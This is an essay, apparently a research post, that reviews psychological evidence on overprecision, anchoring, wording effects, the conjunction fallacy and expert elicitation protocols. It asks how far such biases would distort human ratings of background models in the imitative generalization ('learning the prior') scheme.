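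Some of this may be a statistical artefact. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time and feels equally sure of every answer, but the number they write down varies randomly between 60% and 90%. They will be right 75% of the time whichever number they write, so they will look overconfident on the answers they mark 90% and underconfident on those they mark 60%. Luck can also mislead an experimenter who sorts questions by how many people got them right, since some will look hard only because this group happened to do badly on them.

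The scale can have a similar effect. When people choose between two answers and then say how sure they are, they can't go below 50%, so if they know nothing about the subject, they can only err by being overconfident. Quiz questions are also often interesting because the obvious answer is wrong, as in Lichtenstein and colleagues' example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

They ruled out one of these explanations, luck in sorting the questions, by giving 50 hard questions to 48 new people and 50 easy ones to another 45. The results were almost the same as before. This test doesn't rule out an effect of the scale or of noise in each person's numbers. Soll and colleagues avoided trick questions by choosing cities at random, and still found overprecision, which was worse among participants who hadn't learned the median. Two of the same researchers had earlier found that random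 variation in the width of people's ranges explained some of the misses, but that the ranges were also systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

The hard-easy effect on yes-or-no questions is therefore probably partly an artefact, while overprecision is mostly real. Overprecision is thus a systematic error, so averaging over more labellers wouldn't remove it. The claims in a background model are also likely to be hard, since developers wouldn't need the scheme for questions people find easy.

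### The cost in nats

Suppose people's 90% ranges contain the truth half the time, and their beliefs about each quantity follow a bell curve. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre, and a 50% range extends 0.674. These people label a 50% range as a 90% range, so the spread they state is too small by a factor of k = 1.645 / 0.674, or about 2.4.

Compared with a calibrated prior, this lowers the log prior of the true value by an average of

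(k² − 1)/2 − ln k ≈ 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 nats

per quantity. The first term is the extra penalty for values far from the centre, and the second is a gain because a narrower curve is taller. The true values of 100 independent quantities would therefore score about 160 nats too low.

A rival background model that repeated people's best guesses would get the gain without the penalty, and would score 0.9 nats too high on each quantity. Overprecision thus gives conventional guesses an extra lead over the truth of about 2.5 nats per quantity. One photograph of a husky on grass could overcome only slightly more than that. Unless D contains evidence about the quantity, the conventional guess will score higher than the truth.

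Complete certainty is worse, because no amount of data can raise a prior of zero. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a study in which participants made 7,896 forecasts about share prices, dividing the probability in each forecast among five possible outcomes. They put all the probability on a single outcome only 40 times, and 28 of those forecasts were wrong.

### Remedies

Alpert and Raiffa showed some groups how badly they had done on ten questions, urged them to "Admit what you don't know!" and gave them ten more. Other researchers gave people feedback over several sessions. The table uses figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected to show how often people's 98% ranges missed the true answer before and after feedback. Well-calibrated ranges would miss it 2% of the time.

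| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on ten questions, business students | 39% | 23% |
| Feedback on ten questions, a more mixed class | 21% | 9% |
| Feedback after every session, five sessions | 32% | 20% |
| Feedback after every session, six sessions | 46% | 24% |
| Detailed feedback after every session, four sessions | 39% | 12% |

Training roughly halves the misses, but even the best miss rates are still several times the ideal. The benefit also doesn't reliably carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found a modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. They also found that about a third of their participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training, so it might be cheaper to look for such people than to train everyone. Explaining the task at greater length doesn't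 seem to help. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, 71 people answered 200 questions each, and all but five were overconfident, whether their instructions were short or long.

Changing the question is more promising for a scheme without outcomes, since it requires no feedback. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested a four-step method that asks experts for a lower limit, an upper limit, a best guess, and then their confidence that the range contains the truth. In the usual three-step version, the analyst sets the confidence level in advance. In three small studies of 21, 24 and 34 health experts and ecologists, 80% ranges from the four-step method contained the truth 68% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues estimated the advantage over three steps at 0.61 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04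 to 1.18, so it could be anything from negligible to very large.

Another method is to show people all the possible values, divided into bins, and ask for the probability of each bin. Haran developed a version that reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. In an older comparison that Lichtenstein and colleagues report, 98% ranges missed the true value 34% of the time when people named the limits themselves, but 5% of the time when they gave probabilities for values the experimenters had chosen. Each group had fewer than ten people. Soll and colleagues also used bins, and their participants were still overconfident.

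*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a method closer to the pairwise comparisons Barnes had in mind. People make a series of relative judgments, and a program keeps every value that those judgments haven't ruled out. In four experiments, this method produced much less overconfidence than eight methods that asked for values directly. The result is encouraging for the scheme, although people were judging single quantities rather than whole texts.

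Developers could also correct the answers afterwards. For example, if claims that people give 90% come true 75% of the time, developers could replace every 90% with 75%. Lichtenstein and colleagues object that the corrected numbers may no longer be coherent. Suppose someone gives three competing explanations 90%, 5% and 5%, and their record suggests that 5% should also be corrected, to 15%. The corrected probabilities are 75%, 15% and 15%, which add up to 105%. A single correction for everyone would also be crude, because results vary a lot between people and between questions, as Alpert and Raiffa warned in a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). Labellers who suspect a correction may also start adjusting their answers to allow for it.

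### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters have achieved very good calibration. *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) reports that the American weather service began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that in more than 16,800 forecasts from 1967 and 1968 for the period immediately ahead, these probabilities differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points.

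Weather forecasters can also give well-calibrated ranges. Murphy and Winkler, in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, asked four experienced forecasters to attach probabilities to their forecasts of high and low temperatures. In two experiments of this kind, the temperature fell outside the forecasters' 75% ranges 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal of 25%.

These forecasters answer the same few questions every day and soon find out whether they were right. People judging background models would have neither advantage, because each model makes different claims and nobody would tell them whether a model was correct. The known answers in D don't provide this feedback, because they show how well a model predicts, not how plausible people should have found it beforehand.

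Feedback and repetition may not be enough either. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention an expert who predicted attendance at local cinemas for 175 films or double bills over more than a year, learning the result each time. The expert improved only in the first few days, and the 50% ranges contained the true figure just 37% of the time. In another experiment, weather forecasters predicted rainfall over five days and temperatures up to five days ahead. The true values fell outside their 98% ranges about 30% of the time, so their skill seems to depend on the task. These results are a bad sign for any plan to train labellers on claims with known answers and then trust them on the rest of Z.

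### Faithful prior or reporting error

If developers want the conclusions a person would draw from D, they may have no reason to correct an overconfident prior. A person who is too sure of their guesses would learn too little from surprising data, and a faithful imitation would too. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggest in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. They point out that coherent people who don't learn the outcomes as they go can't always expect to be calibrated. Suppose someone gives an 80% probability to each of 100 claims that all depend on whether inflation stays low. Nearly all the claims will come true or nearly all will fail, and neither result would show that 80% was unreasonable.

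People sometimes act on their overconfidence, which suggests that they believe what they report. A press release from the Association for Psychological Science describes experiments by Albert Mannes and Don Moore in which the more confident people were in an estimate, the less they adjusted it in response to feedback or the consequences of being wrong. In a much smaller experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, six people divided the possible values of a quantity into three ranges that they called equally likely. A few days later, they strongly preferred to bet on the middle range, so they were apparently even surer of their best guesses than they had said.

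But other evidence suggests that people don't believe their own ranges. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* recounts an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% ranges and later estimated that these would contain the truth far less often, for example 50% of the time, which is close to how often such ranges usually do. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, cites an experiment that asked for 80% ranges in two ways. The ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave them directly and 57% of the time when people judged each limit separately. The same belief should produce the same range either way, so at least one set of answers didn't accurately reflect what people believed.

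One explanation for overly narrow ranges is that people try to be helpful. If a friend asks when Mozart was born, "between 1600 and 1900" is safe but too wide to be useful, so people may give a narrower range even when an experimenter has asked for a safe one. Developers shouldn't want to copy this habit, because it reflects how people talk rather than what they believe.

Probably both accounts are partly right. A hit rate of 57% is far below 80%, so asking for the limits separately fixed less than half of the problem. To measure how much of the rest is reporting error, researchers could adapt the meteorologist's bet and let people bet either on their own 90% range or on drawing red from an urn that is 90% red. People who believe their ranges will have no preference, while people who prefer the urn have stated ranges narrower than their beliefs justify. If they then widen their ranges and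 still stand by the wider ones a month later, without having learned any answers, reflection has corrected a reporting error.

If people widen their ranges only after learning how often they were wrong, their beliefs have changed. Developers who want to preserve people's present beliefs would have to keep the narrow ranges. But Christiano asked for something closer to what a person would believe after careful thought, and a careful person might well take into account that people's 90% ranges usually miss half the time. By that standard, developers could justify a wider prior, provided people accept it themselves when they see the evidence.

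## Laboratory experiments on anchors, wording and order

People's answers also depend on numbers they have just seen, on how many possibilities a question lists and on how much detail a description contains, none of which is evidence about the claim itself. Developers could correct for overprecision by widening everyone's priors, but that would not remove these effects. A search over background models could exploit some of them.

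### Anchors

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of that difference, a share psychologists call the anchoring index. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

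Anchoring has replicated very well, at least in its standard form. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions with 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Participants who read that more than 100 babies are born in the United States each day estimated 3,200 on average, while those who read that the number was below 50,000 estimated 26,700. The effect appeared for every question in every sample, and the two groups differed by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations.

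These anchors weren't random, though, and a participant could reasonably take "below 50,000" as a hint. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, but a smaller effect or none when the number was random or people only saw it in passing. In one experiment where people only saw the number in passing, they were apparently willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at Studio 17. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* lists two attempts to replicate such effects, and both failed.

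Anchors also affect experts. Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, gave 170 Polish property professionals a description of a flat that five experts had valued at 217,000 zlotys on average. Professionals who saw a proposed price of 139,000 valued it at about 196,000, and those who saw 295,000 valued it at about 268,000. The anchoring index was 46%, meaning that the difference between the valuations was 46% of the difference between the proposed prices. More experienced professionals were no more accurate. Valuers can learn something about a flat's value from a proposed price, but *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) reports that experienced legal professionals moved their sentences towards a sentencing demand even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice.

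A stray number on a labeller's screen is therefore unlikely to do much harm. A number in the guidebook is more dangerous because the labeller has to consider whether it is right, as the participants did with the wheel. Suppose a labeller would put the average husky at 25 kg, with a standard deviation of 8 kg, and the guidebook gives 45 kg. That is 2.5 standard deviations away, so the guidebook should receive a penalty of 3.1 nats. But if reading it pulls the labeller's own guess 46% of the way towards 45 kg, as with the property professionals, the penalty falls to 0.9 nats. A guidebook that gave 25 kg would have no penalty in either case, so anchoring narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad guidebooks.

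### Equal shares and longer lists

People who know little about a question tend to give every listed possibility the same probability. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) suggests that they start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know, so their answers depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. In five studies, the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

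The wording of a question can imply the division. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) put questions of this kind to 603 Americans, about half of whom saw each wording.

| Subject of the question | Equal share, two possibilities | Average answer | Equal share, several possibilities | Average answer |
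|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day being the hottest of the week | 50% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| The hottest day being one of five | 50% | 57% | 71% | 67% |
| A sports result | 50% | 28% | 14% | 25% |
| A share rising more than 29 others | 50% | 20% | 3% | 18% |
| A candidate getting a job | 50% | 60% | 10% | 48% |

The wording clearly affected answers to the job question and both weather questions. For the sports question, the result depended on the statistical test, and the question about shares showed no reliable difference. The effects were mostly smaller than in the original experiments, which had only 20 to 53 people in each group for these questions.

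A related effect, unpacking, occurs when someone lists the parts of an event. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions, not events. Each description has some support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Listing the parts of an event reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the parts together can have more support than the event had on its own. In one study, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

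When people judge the probabilities of an event's parts separately, the sum is often higher than their estimate for the whole event. Mentioning examples in a single question raises estimates less reliably. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that typical examples made little difference and that unusual ones could lower the estimate. People asked about death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" gave a lower figure than people asked only about death from disease, perhaps because the examples drew their attention to rare causes of death.

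These effects would change how a labeller rates a claim such as "huskies are a working breed". Suppose the labeller believes the claim with a probability of 40%, and their answer is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on that belief and 30% on an equal split across the options. These are roughly the weights that would explain the answers to the job question above.

| Format | Equal share for "working breed" | Answer |
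|---|---|---|
| Are huskies a working breed or not? | 1/2 | 43% |
| Are they a working, hunting, guard, companion or show breed? | 1/5 | 34% |
| Are they a sled-pulling, herding, cart-pulling or other working breed, or not a working breed? | 4/5 | 52% |

The highest and lowest answers differ by 0.4 nats, even though the belief never changed. Developers can standardize their questions more easily than they can standardize the guidebooks. One guidebook may refer to working breeds while another lists sleds, herds and carts. If a hundred such differences all favoured the same guidebook, they would add up to about 42 nats.

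### The appeal of a detailed story

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

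Professional forecasters made the same error about a real question. In 1982, one group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension, gave 0.47%. Requiring an invasion as well can only lower the probability, but it raised the average forecast by 1.2 nats.

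Tversky and Kahneman had earlier traced errors like these to representativeness, the habit of judging probability by resemblance. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants were told that 70 of the 100 people were engineers, and the rest were told 30. That difference should have changed the odds by a factor of 5.44, or 1.7 nats, but both groups gave nearly the same answers. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, people ignored the proportions and said 50%. Labellers who know that nearly every guidebook a search produces is wrong might likewise forget this when judging a particular one.

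Critics of the Linda experiment reply that some of the effect is linguistic. When "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and feminist", people may take it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. "Probable" can also mean believable, or plausible as a story. Fewer people commit the fallacy when asked for numbers of people. In one of the 1983 studies, participants estimated what share of men had had a heart attack, and what share were over 55 and had had one. Of those asked for percentages, 65% committed the fallacy, compared with 25% of those asked for numbers out of 100. Ralph Hertwig, who favoured the linguistic explanation, and Kahneman later ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The effect still appeared in some of the frequency questions, and the two sides still disagreed about why.

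The linguistic reply may clear participants of bad reasoning, but it doesn't help imitative generalization. The scheme asks people which guidebook is more plausible. If they take this to mean which one tells the better story, their answers will accurately report that, not which guidebook they think is more likely to be true.

The conjunction effect is probably the most dangerous of the four because a search can always add detail. Anchoring and partition dependence mostly blur the differences between guidebooks, whereas the conjunction effect steers the search towards more detailed ones. In the husky example, the wolf guidebook had a lead of about 9 nats. Suppose the snow guidebook now includes a cause for its bizarre rule, which is that Siberian trappers used the word "husky" for any animal they could make out against snow, and dealers kept up the custom. If every such detail added 1.2 nats,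 as in the forecasters' case, eight of them would erase the lead. Nobody knows whether the gains would add up like this. But the known labels in D would not offset them, since a story about trappers doesn't change the guidebook's prediction for any photograph.

Repetition may have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman point out that consistent information makes people more confident, and that information is often consistent because it is redundant. A guidebook that made one point in five ways could therefore seem better supported than one that made it once.

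Developers could avoid the conjunction effect by splitting each guidebook into claims. People would judge each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and a computer would add the log probabilities. Every claim would then lower the total or leave it unchanged, so adding a story about trappers could never raise it. But people would have to give probabilities, often very close to 100%, where O'Hagan's imaginary taxi drivers couldn't tell one number from another. Someone would also have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, which would bring back the unpacking effect.

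### Comparisons instead of numbers

The labellers in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* compare two guidebooks instead of giving numbers. This would avoid some problems, because numerical answers depend heavily on how people have to express them. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie's *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* reports that trial judges imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years.

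Tversky and Kahneman found a similar problem with probabilities. For each of 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named values that they thought had 9 to 1 odds of being too high or too low. A second group was given the first group's median values and estimated the odds, with a median answer of 3 to 1. The two methods should give the same result but differed by 1.1 nats in log odds. The first group was overconfident and the second underconfident.

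Comparisons don't prevent the conjunction fallacy, however. The 85% who chose the feminist bank teller were comparing two descriptions. In another experiment, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most chose the seven draws, which have a 48% chance of success. They probably started from 90% and didn't lower it enough. People would be prone to overestimate in the same way the chance that a guidebook of 1,000 claims is entirely correct when each claim looks 99% certain.

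Ding and Feldman also tested partition dependence by letting people choose between a fixed reward and a riskier one that depended on a share price. The wording made no reliable difference: 21% took the risk with the wording that suggested two possibilities and 24% with the other, compared with 23% and 11% in the original study. This doesn't show that choosing removes partition dependence, because the wording also had no reliable effect when people answered the corresponding share-price question with a number.

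Choices also depend on wording. Klein and colleagues repeated a problem in which people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Describing the options in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost shifted choices by 0.6 standard deviations. Asking whether a country should "forbid" speeches against democracy, rather than "allow" them, shifted answers by almost 2 standard deviations. People also agreed more with a quotation when they thought it came from George Washington than from Osama bin Laden. These questions are about policies and opinions, not the plausibility of hypotheses, but a search that can change a guidebook's wording could probably find similar effects.

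Hiring different labellers is unlikely to help. Effect sizes in that project depended mostly on which effect was being tested and hardly at all on the sample. They were similar in the laboratory and online, and in the United States and elsewhere.

### Order, circular choices and second answers

A 1997 Gallup poll asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among people asked about the man first, 50% said Clinton was honest and 68% said Gore was. Among people asked about him second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap between the two men was 3 points instead of 18. Klein and colleagues confirmed another order effect: people were more willing to admit reporters from a hostile country if they had first considered whether that country should admit reporters from their own. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations.

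Developers can deal with the simplest order effects by randomizing which guidebook comes first. If labellers slightly favour whichever they read first, the bias then cancels on average. Randomizing doesn't restore a gap between two items that shrinks whenever people see them together, and it doesn't help if labellers judge the rest of the day's guidebooks against the first few.

Choices can also be circular, with a person choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1969, Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly bigger prize and a slightly lower chance of winning than the last. Some people chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked about equal, but the better chance when the gambles were far apart in the series. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that most such data are also consistent with people whose preferences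 vary from moment to moment but are never circular at any one moment. Truly circular preferences may therefore be rare, at least for gambles.

Even a few cyclic preferences would matter for guidebooks. A labeller might compare three versions, each slightly more detailed and slightly less believable than the one before. They might prefer the second to the first and the third to the second for the added detail, but the first to the third because the loss of believability is now obvious. A search that compared only neighbouring versions would end up with the third.

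People often contradict themselves even when their choices don't form a cycle. When economists offer the same pair of risky options twice, people typically reverse between a fifth and a third of their choices. If each choice has the same independent chance of error, a reversal rate of 25% means people pick the option they like less about 15% of the time. A network trained on comparisons with that error rate would learn a gap of about 1.7 nats between the two options, whatever the real difference was.

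### Coherent beliefs with noise

Some psychologists think that much of this incoherence hides coherent beliefs. In a model that Fintan Costello and Paul Watts published in 2014, people judge a probability by recalling or imagining cases and counting those in which the claim is true. They misread each case with probability d. Someone whose memory supports a probability p will then report, on average,

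p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 0.1, reports average 10% for impossible claims and 90% for certain ones.

In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. The model predicts that this combination of people's reports will also average zero, because the noise adds d to each of the four reports and the d's cancel. Costello and Watts asked people about events such as weather and found averages very close to zero, although the same people committed the conjunction fallacy. Other combinations, in which the d's don't cancel, deviated from the values that probability theory requires, in the direction the model predicts.

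The Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, gives a reason for the pull towards 50%. People imagine N cases, find the claim true in S of them, and report

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β represents a cautious assumption that extreme probabilities are unlikely. With so few cases to go on, this caution makes their answers more accurate, at the cost of coherence. If N is 8 and β is 1, the average report is the same as in the noise model with d = 0.1. The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain if it is cold. In two experiments, the Bayesian sampler predicted average answers better. Which model better matched the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people imagine.

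Both models can explain unpacking. Judging an event in three parts adds the noise three times instead of once, so the total should exceed the single judgment by 2d. In the study of causes of death, the excess of 15 points for natural causes implies a d of 0.075. The same students put unnatural causes at 32% as a whole and 53% in three parts, which implies a d of 0.105. These values are close enough that a common correction looks possible. But the simplest version doesn't explain the Linda result. If d is the same for every description, noise alone should produce the conjunction fallacy less than half the time, not 85% of the time. Costello and Watts therefore allow more noise in judgments of combined events, and the Bayesian sampler allows for people imagining fewer cases of them. Either change can produce high rates of the fallacy, but it also adds another adjustable parameter.

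If one of these models is right and developers know d, they can infer beliefs from average reports. Partition dependence might be reversible in a similar way. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats an answer as a mixture of support for the event and a prior belief, and looks for ways to reduce the bias. But the weights in the mixture don't seem to be stable. To explain Ding and Feldman's data, a prior of equal shares would need a weight of about 15% for the question about one day's weather and 47% for the question about five days, even though the same people answered both.

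A more serious difficulty is that log priors depend on very small probabilities, which the noise almost hides.

| Belief | Average report if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 10.8% |
| 0.1% | 10.08% |
| 0.01% | 10.008% |

The last two beliefs differ by 2.3 nats, but the reports differ by only 0.07 percentage points. If individual reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, developers would need about 150,000 ratings of each claim and an almost perfect estimate of d to detect the difference reliably. Comparisons would do no better if people made them by imagining cases. Someone who imagined eight cases for each claim would usually find neither claim true in any of them and would have to guess. A network trained on their choices would learn a gap of about 0.01 nats instead of 2.3.

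Both models were designed for events people can count, such as rainy days. Labellers who reject the snow guidebook have a reason for finding the rule absurd, and probably don't imagine eight worlds and count the breeds named after the ground. They may choose much more reliably than the models predict, but in that case developers can't rely on the models to correct the labellers' answers.

### Attempts at debiasing

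In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned participants that an anchor number might influence them, and it still did. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 participants, found that debiasing instructions reduced anchoring but that incentives had little or no effect. More extreme anchors and mental distraction increased anchoring, while people who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected. The results fitted fairly well with noise-based explanations and with the older idea that people adjust too little from a starting point.

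Asking for reasons against the anchor seems to be more useful. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked 60 car experts to value a used car after hearing someone suggest a price. Experts who first had to say why the price might be wrong still moved towards it, but less than the others did. In imitative generalization, labellers could list reasons a guidebook might be wrong before they rate it. This would take longer but wouldn't require knowing the right answer.

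Correcting each labeller individually is less promising. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that tests of how easily a person is anchored have very low reliability. Developers couldn't use these tests to decide whose answers to adjust, or to hire people who resist anchors.

Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with an educational game reduced several biases, including anchoring, by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. A training video was less effective at first, but its effect lasted about as well. The tests resembled the problems people had trained on, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over to judging long texts. Knowing statistics doesn't seem to be enough to avoid such errors. When Linda's two descriptions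 were part of a longer list, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked them in the wrong order.

Payments work better against the conjunction fallacy than against anchoring. When Gary Charness and colleagues paid students for a correct answer about Linda, the error rate fell from 58% to 33%. Among groups of three who could discuss the question and were also paid for a correct answer, it fell to about 10%. Developers could mark this question without knowing anything about Linda, because logic alone settles the answer. They could pay labellers for coherence in the same way, by occasionally showing them a guidebook next to a copy with one claim removed. The shorter copy is always at least as probable, so labellers would soon learn to choose it, but perhaps only when they noticed that one text contained the other. But the search mostly compares guidebooks that make different claims,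 and developers have no rule for checking whether a labeller was wrong to prefer the more vivid one.

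## Professional elicitation studies

Nuclear regulators, food safety agencies and volcano observatories regularly need numbers that nobody has measured. They can't wait for psychologists to agree on why people misjudge probabilities, so they question experts under a protocol, a fixed procedure designed to limit the known errors. Colson and Cooke trace the practice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which documented its procedure in 1975 and found that its experts disagreed widely. Today's protocols show how good human judgments can be when people take care over each one, and how much work that takes.

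### Four protocols from the participant's side

The European Food Safety Authority trains its staff in three standard methods: Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke (Sahlin, 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). A fourth, IDEA, grew out of the Australian government's efforts to improve its biosecurity decisions.

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the classical model in 1988. Each participant answers alone, in an interview or on a questionnaire, and gives three numbers for each quantity: a median and the two ends of a 90% range. Some of the questions are calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. One American study asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016; the answer was 200. The analyst scores everyone on these questions, then pools the answers using a formula that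 gives the best scorers the most weight. Participants don't see each other's numbers or revise their own.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts follow a series of steps in a meeting, which Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. The experts practise on a toy problem, then tell the group about their expertise, their evidence and any interest they have in the result. Each expert privately writes down a minimum and maximum, then a median and quartiles. A facilitator fits a curve to each set of numbers and shows all the curves to the group, who discuss the differences and settle on a single curve without having to change their own minds. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

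In a Delphi study, participants answer questions, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. They don't have to meet. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, report that researchers have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. The European Food Safety Authority's version needs no consensus threshold because it fixes the number of rounds in advance and pools the final answers.

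IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Participants first answer privately, using the four-step questions that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested. They then see the group's answers under code names, discuss them with a facilitator's help, and answer privately again. Participants don't have to agree, and the analyst averages their second answers.

| Step | Error it should prevent | Protocol |
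|---|---|---|
| Answering privately before seeing other answers | Deferring to a senior or forceful colleague | All four |
| Giving the limits before the best guess | Anchoring on the best guess | SHELF, IDEA |
| Holding back past data until the first answers are in | Anchoring on the figures supplied | IDEA |
| Listing one's evidence | Relying on whatever comes to mind first | SHELF |
| Declaring interests | Estimates that serve the expert | SHELF |
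| Discussing differences | Misread questions and overlooked evidence | SHELF, IDEA |
| Describing an impartial observer's view | Defending a position | SHELF |
| Answering calibration questions | Trusting experts who are confident but wrong | Classical model, optional in IDEA |

Misread questions can ruin a group's average. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a group that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. All but one of them put it at 0.5 or lower, yet the average was 10.16. After discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, more because the answers now reflected what people believed than because people had learned something new. Divers later recorded 0.14.

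Most of the other steps have less evidence behind them than their long use suggests. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) note that much of the advice on training comes from good practice, and that nobody has rigorously measured how much training or a skilled facilitator improves the answers under these protocols. They also know of no study that measures how answers change when experts are asked more questions in a day.

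### How Cooke's method scores an expert

A calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities should miss the true value about once. If the questions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability that such an expert would miss more than once by bad luck.

| Misses in ten questions | Chance of at least this many for a calibrated expert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
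| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.002 |

An analyst who rejected every expert with three or more misses would therefore reject 7% of the calibrated ones. Cooke's method doesn't reject anyone at this stage, but it uses a probability of this kind as the expert's statistical accuracy score. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the chance that a calibrated expert's results would fit the stated probabilities at least as badly as this expert's results do. It shouldn't be read as the probability that the expert is calibrated.

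The full score also takes account of where the true values fall. An expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If p stands for these expected shares, s for the observed shares and N for the number of questions, the analyst computes

T = 2N Σ s ln(s / p)

and looks up the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. Suppose three true values in ten fall below the expert's ranges, two fall above them, and the other five split three and two around the medians. T is then 10.6 and the score is 0.014. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values can do even worse. If every true value lies above the median, T is 16.0 and the score is about 0.001. The method can thus catch people whose estimates all lean the same way.

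The analyst then multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for many misses by giving narrow ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled answers the best score. Under this rule, experts do best over a long series of questions by stating what they believe, but this isn't guaranteed over a short series.

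### The Great Lakes study

The St. Lawrence Seaway lets ocean-going ships reach the Great Lakes, and some of them have brought invasive species. Unlike the savings on transport, the damage is hard to count, because nobody can observe the lakes as they would have been without the invaders. Rothlisberger and colleagues (2012) used the classical model to estimate the damage, and Colson and Cooke describe the study in detail.

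Nine specialists each answered 54 questions. Thirteen were calibration questions about 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats landed and how many days anglers spent fishing. Government reports later supplied the answers. The other 41 were the targets, the questions the researchers wanted answered. They covered the same quantities in 2025, and what the figures for 2006 and 2025 would have been if ships had never brought in any species.

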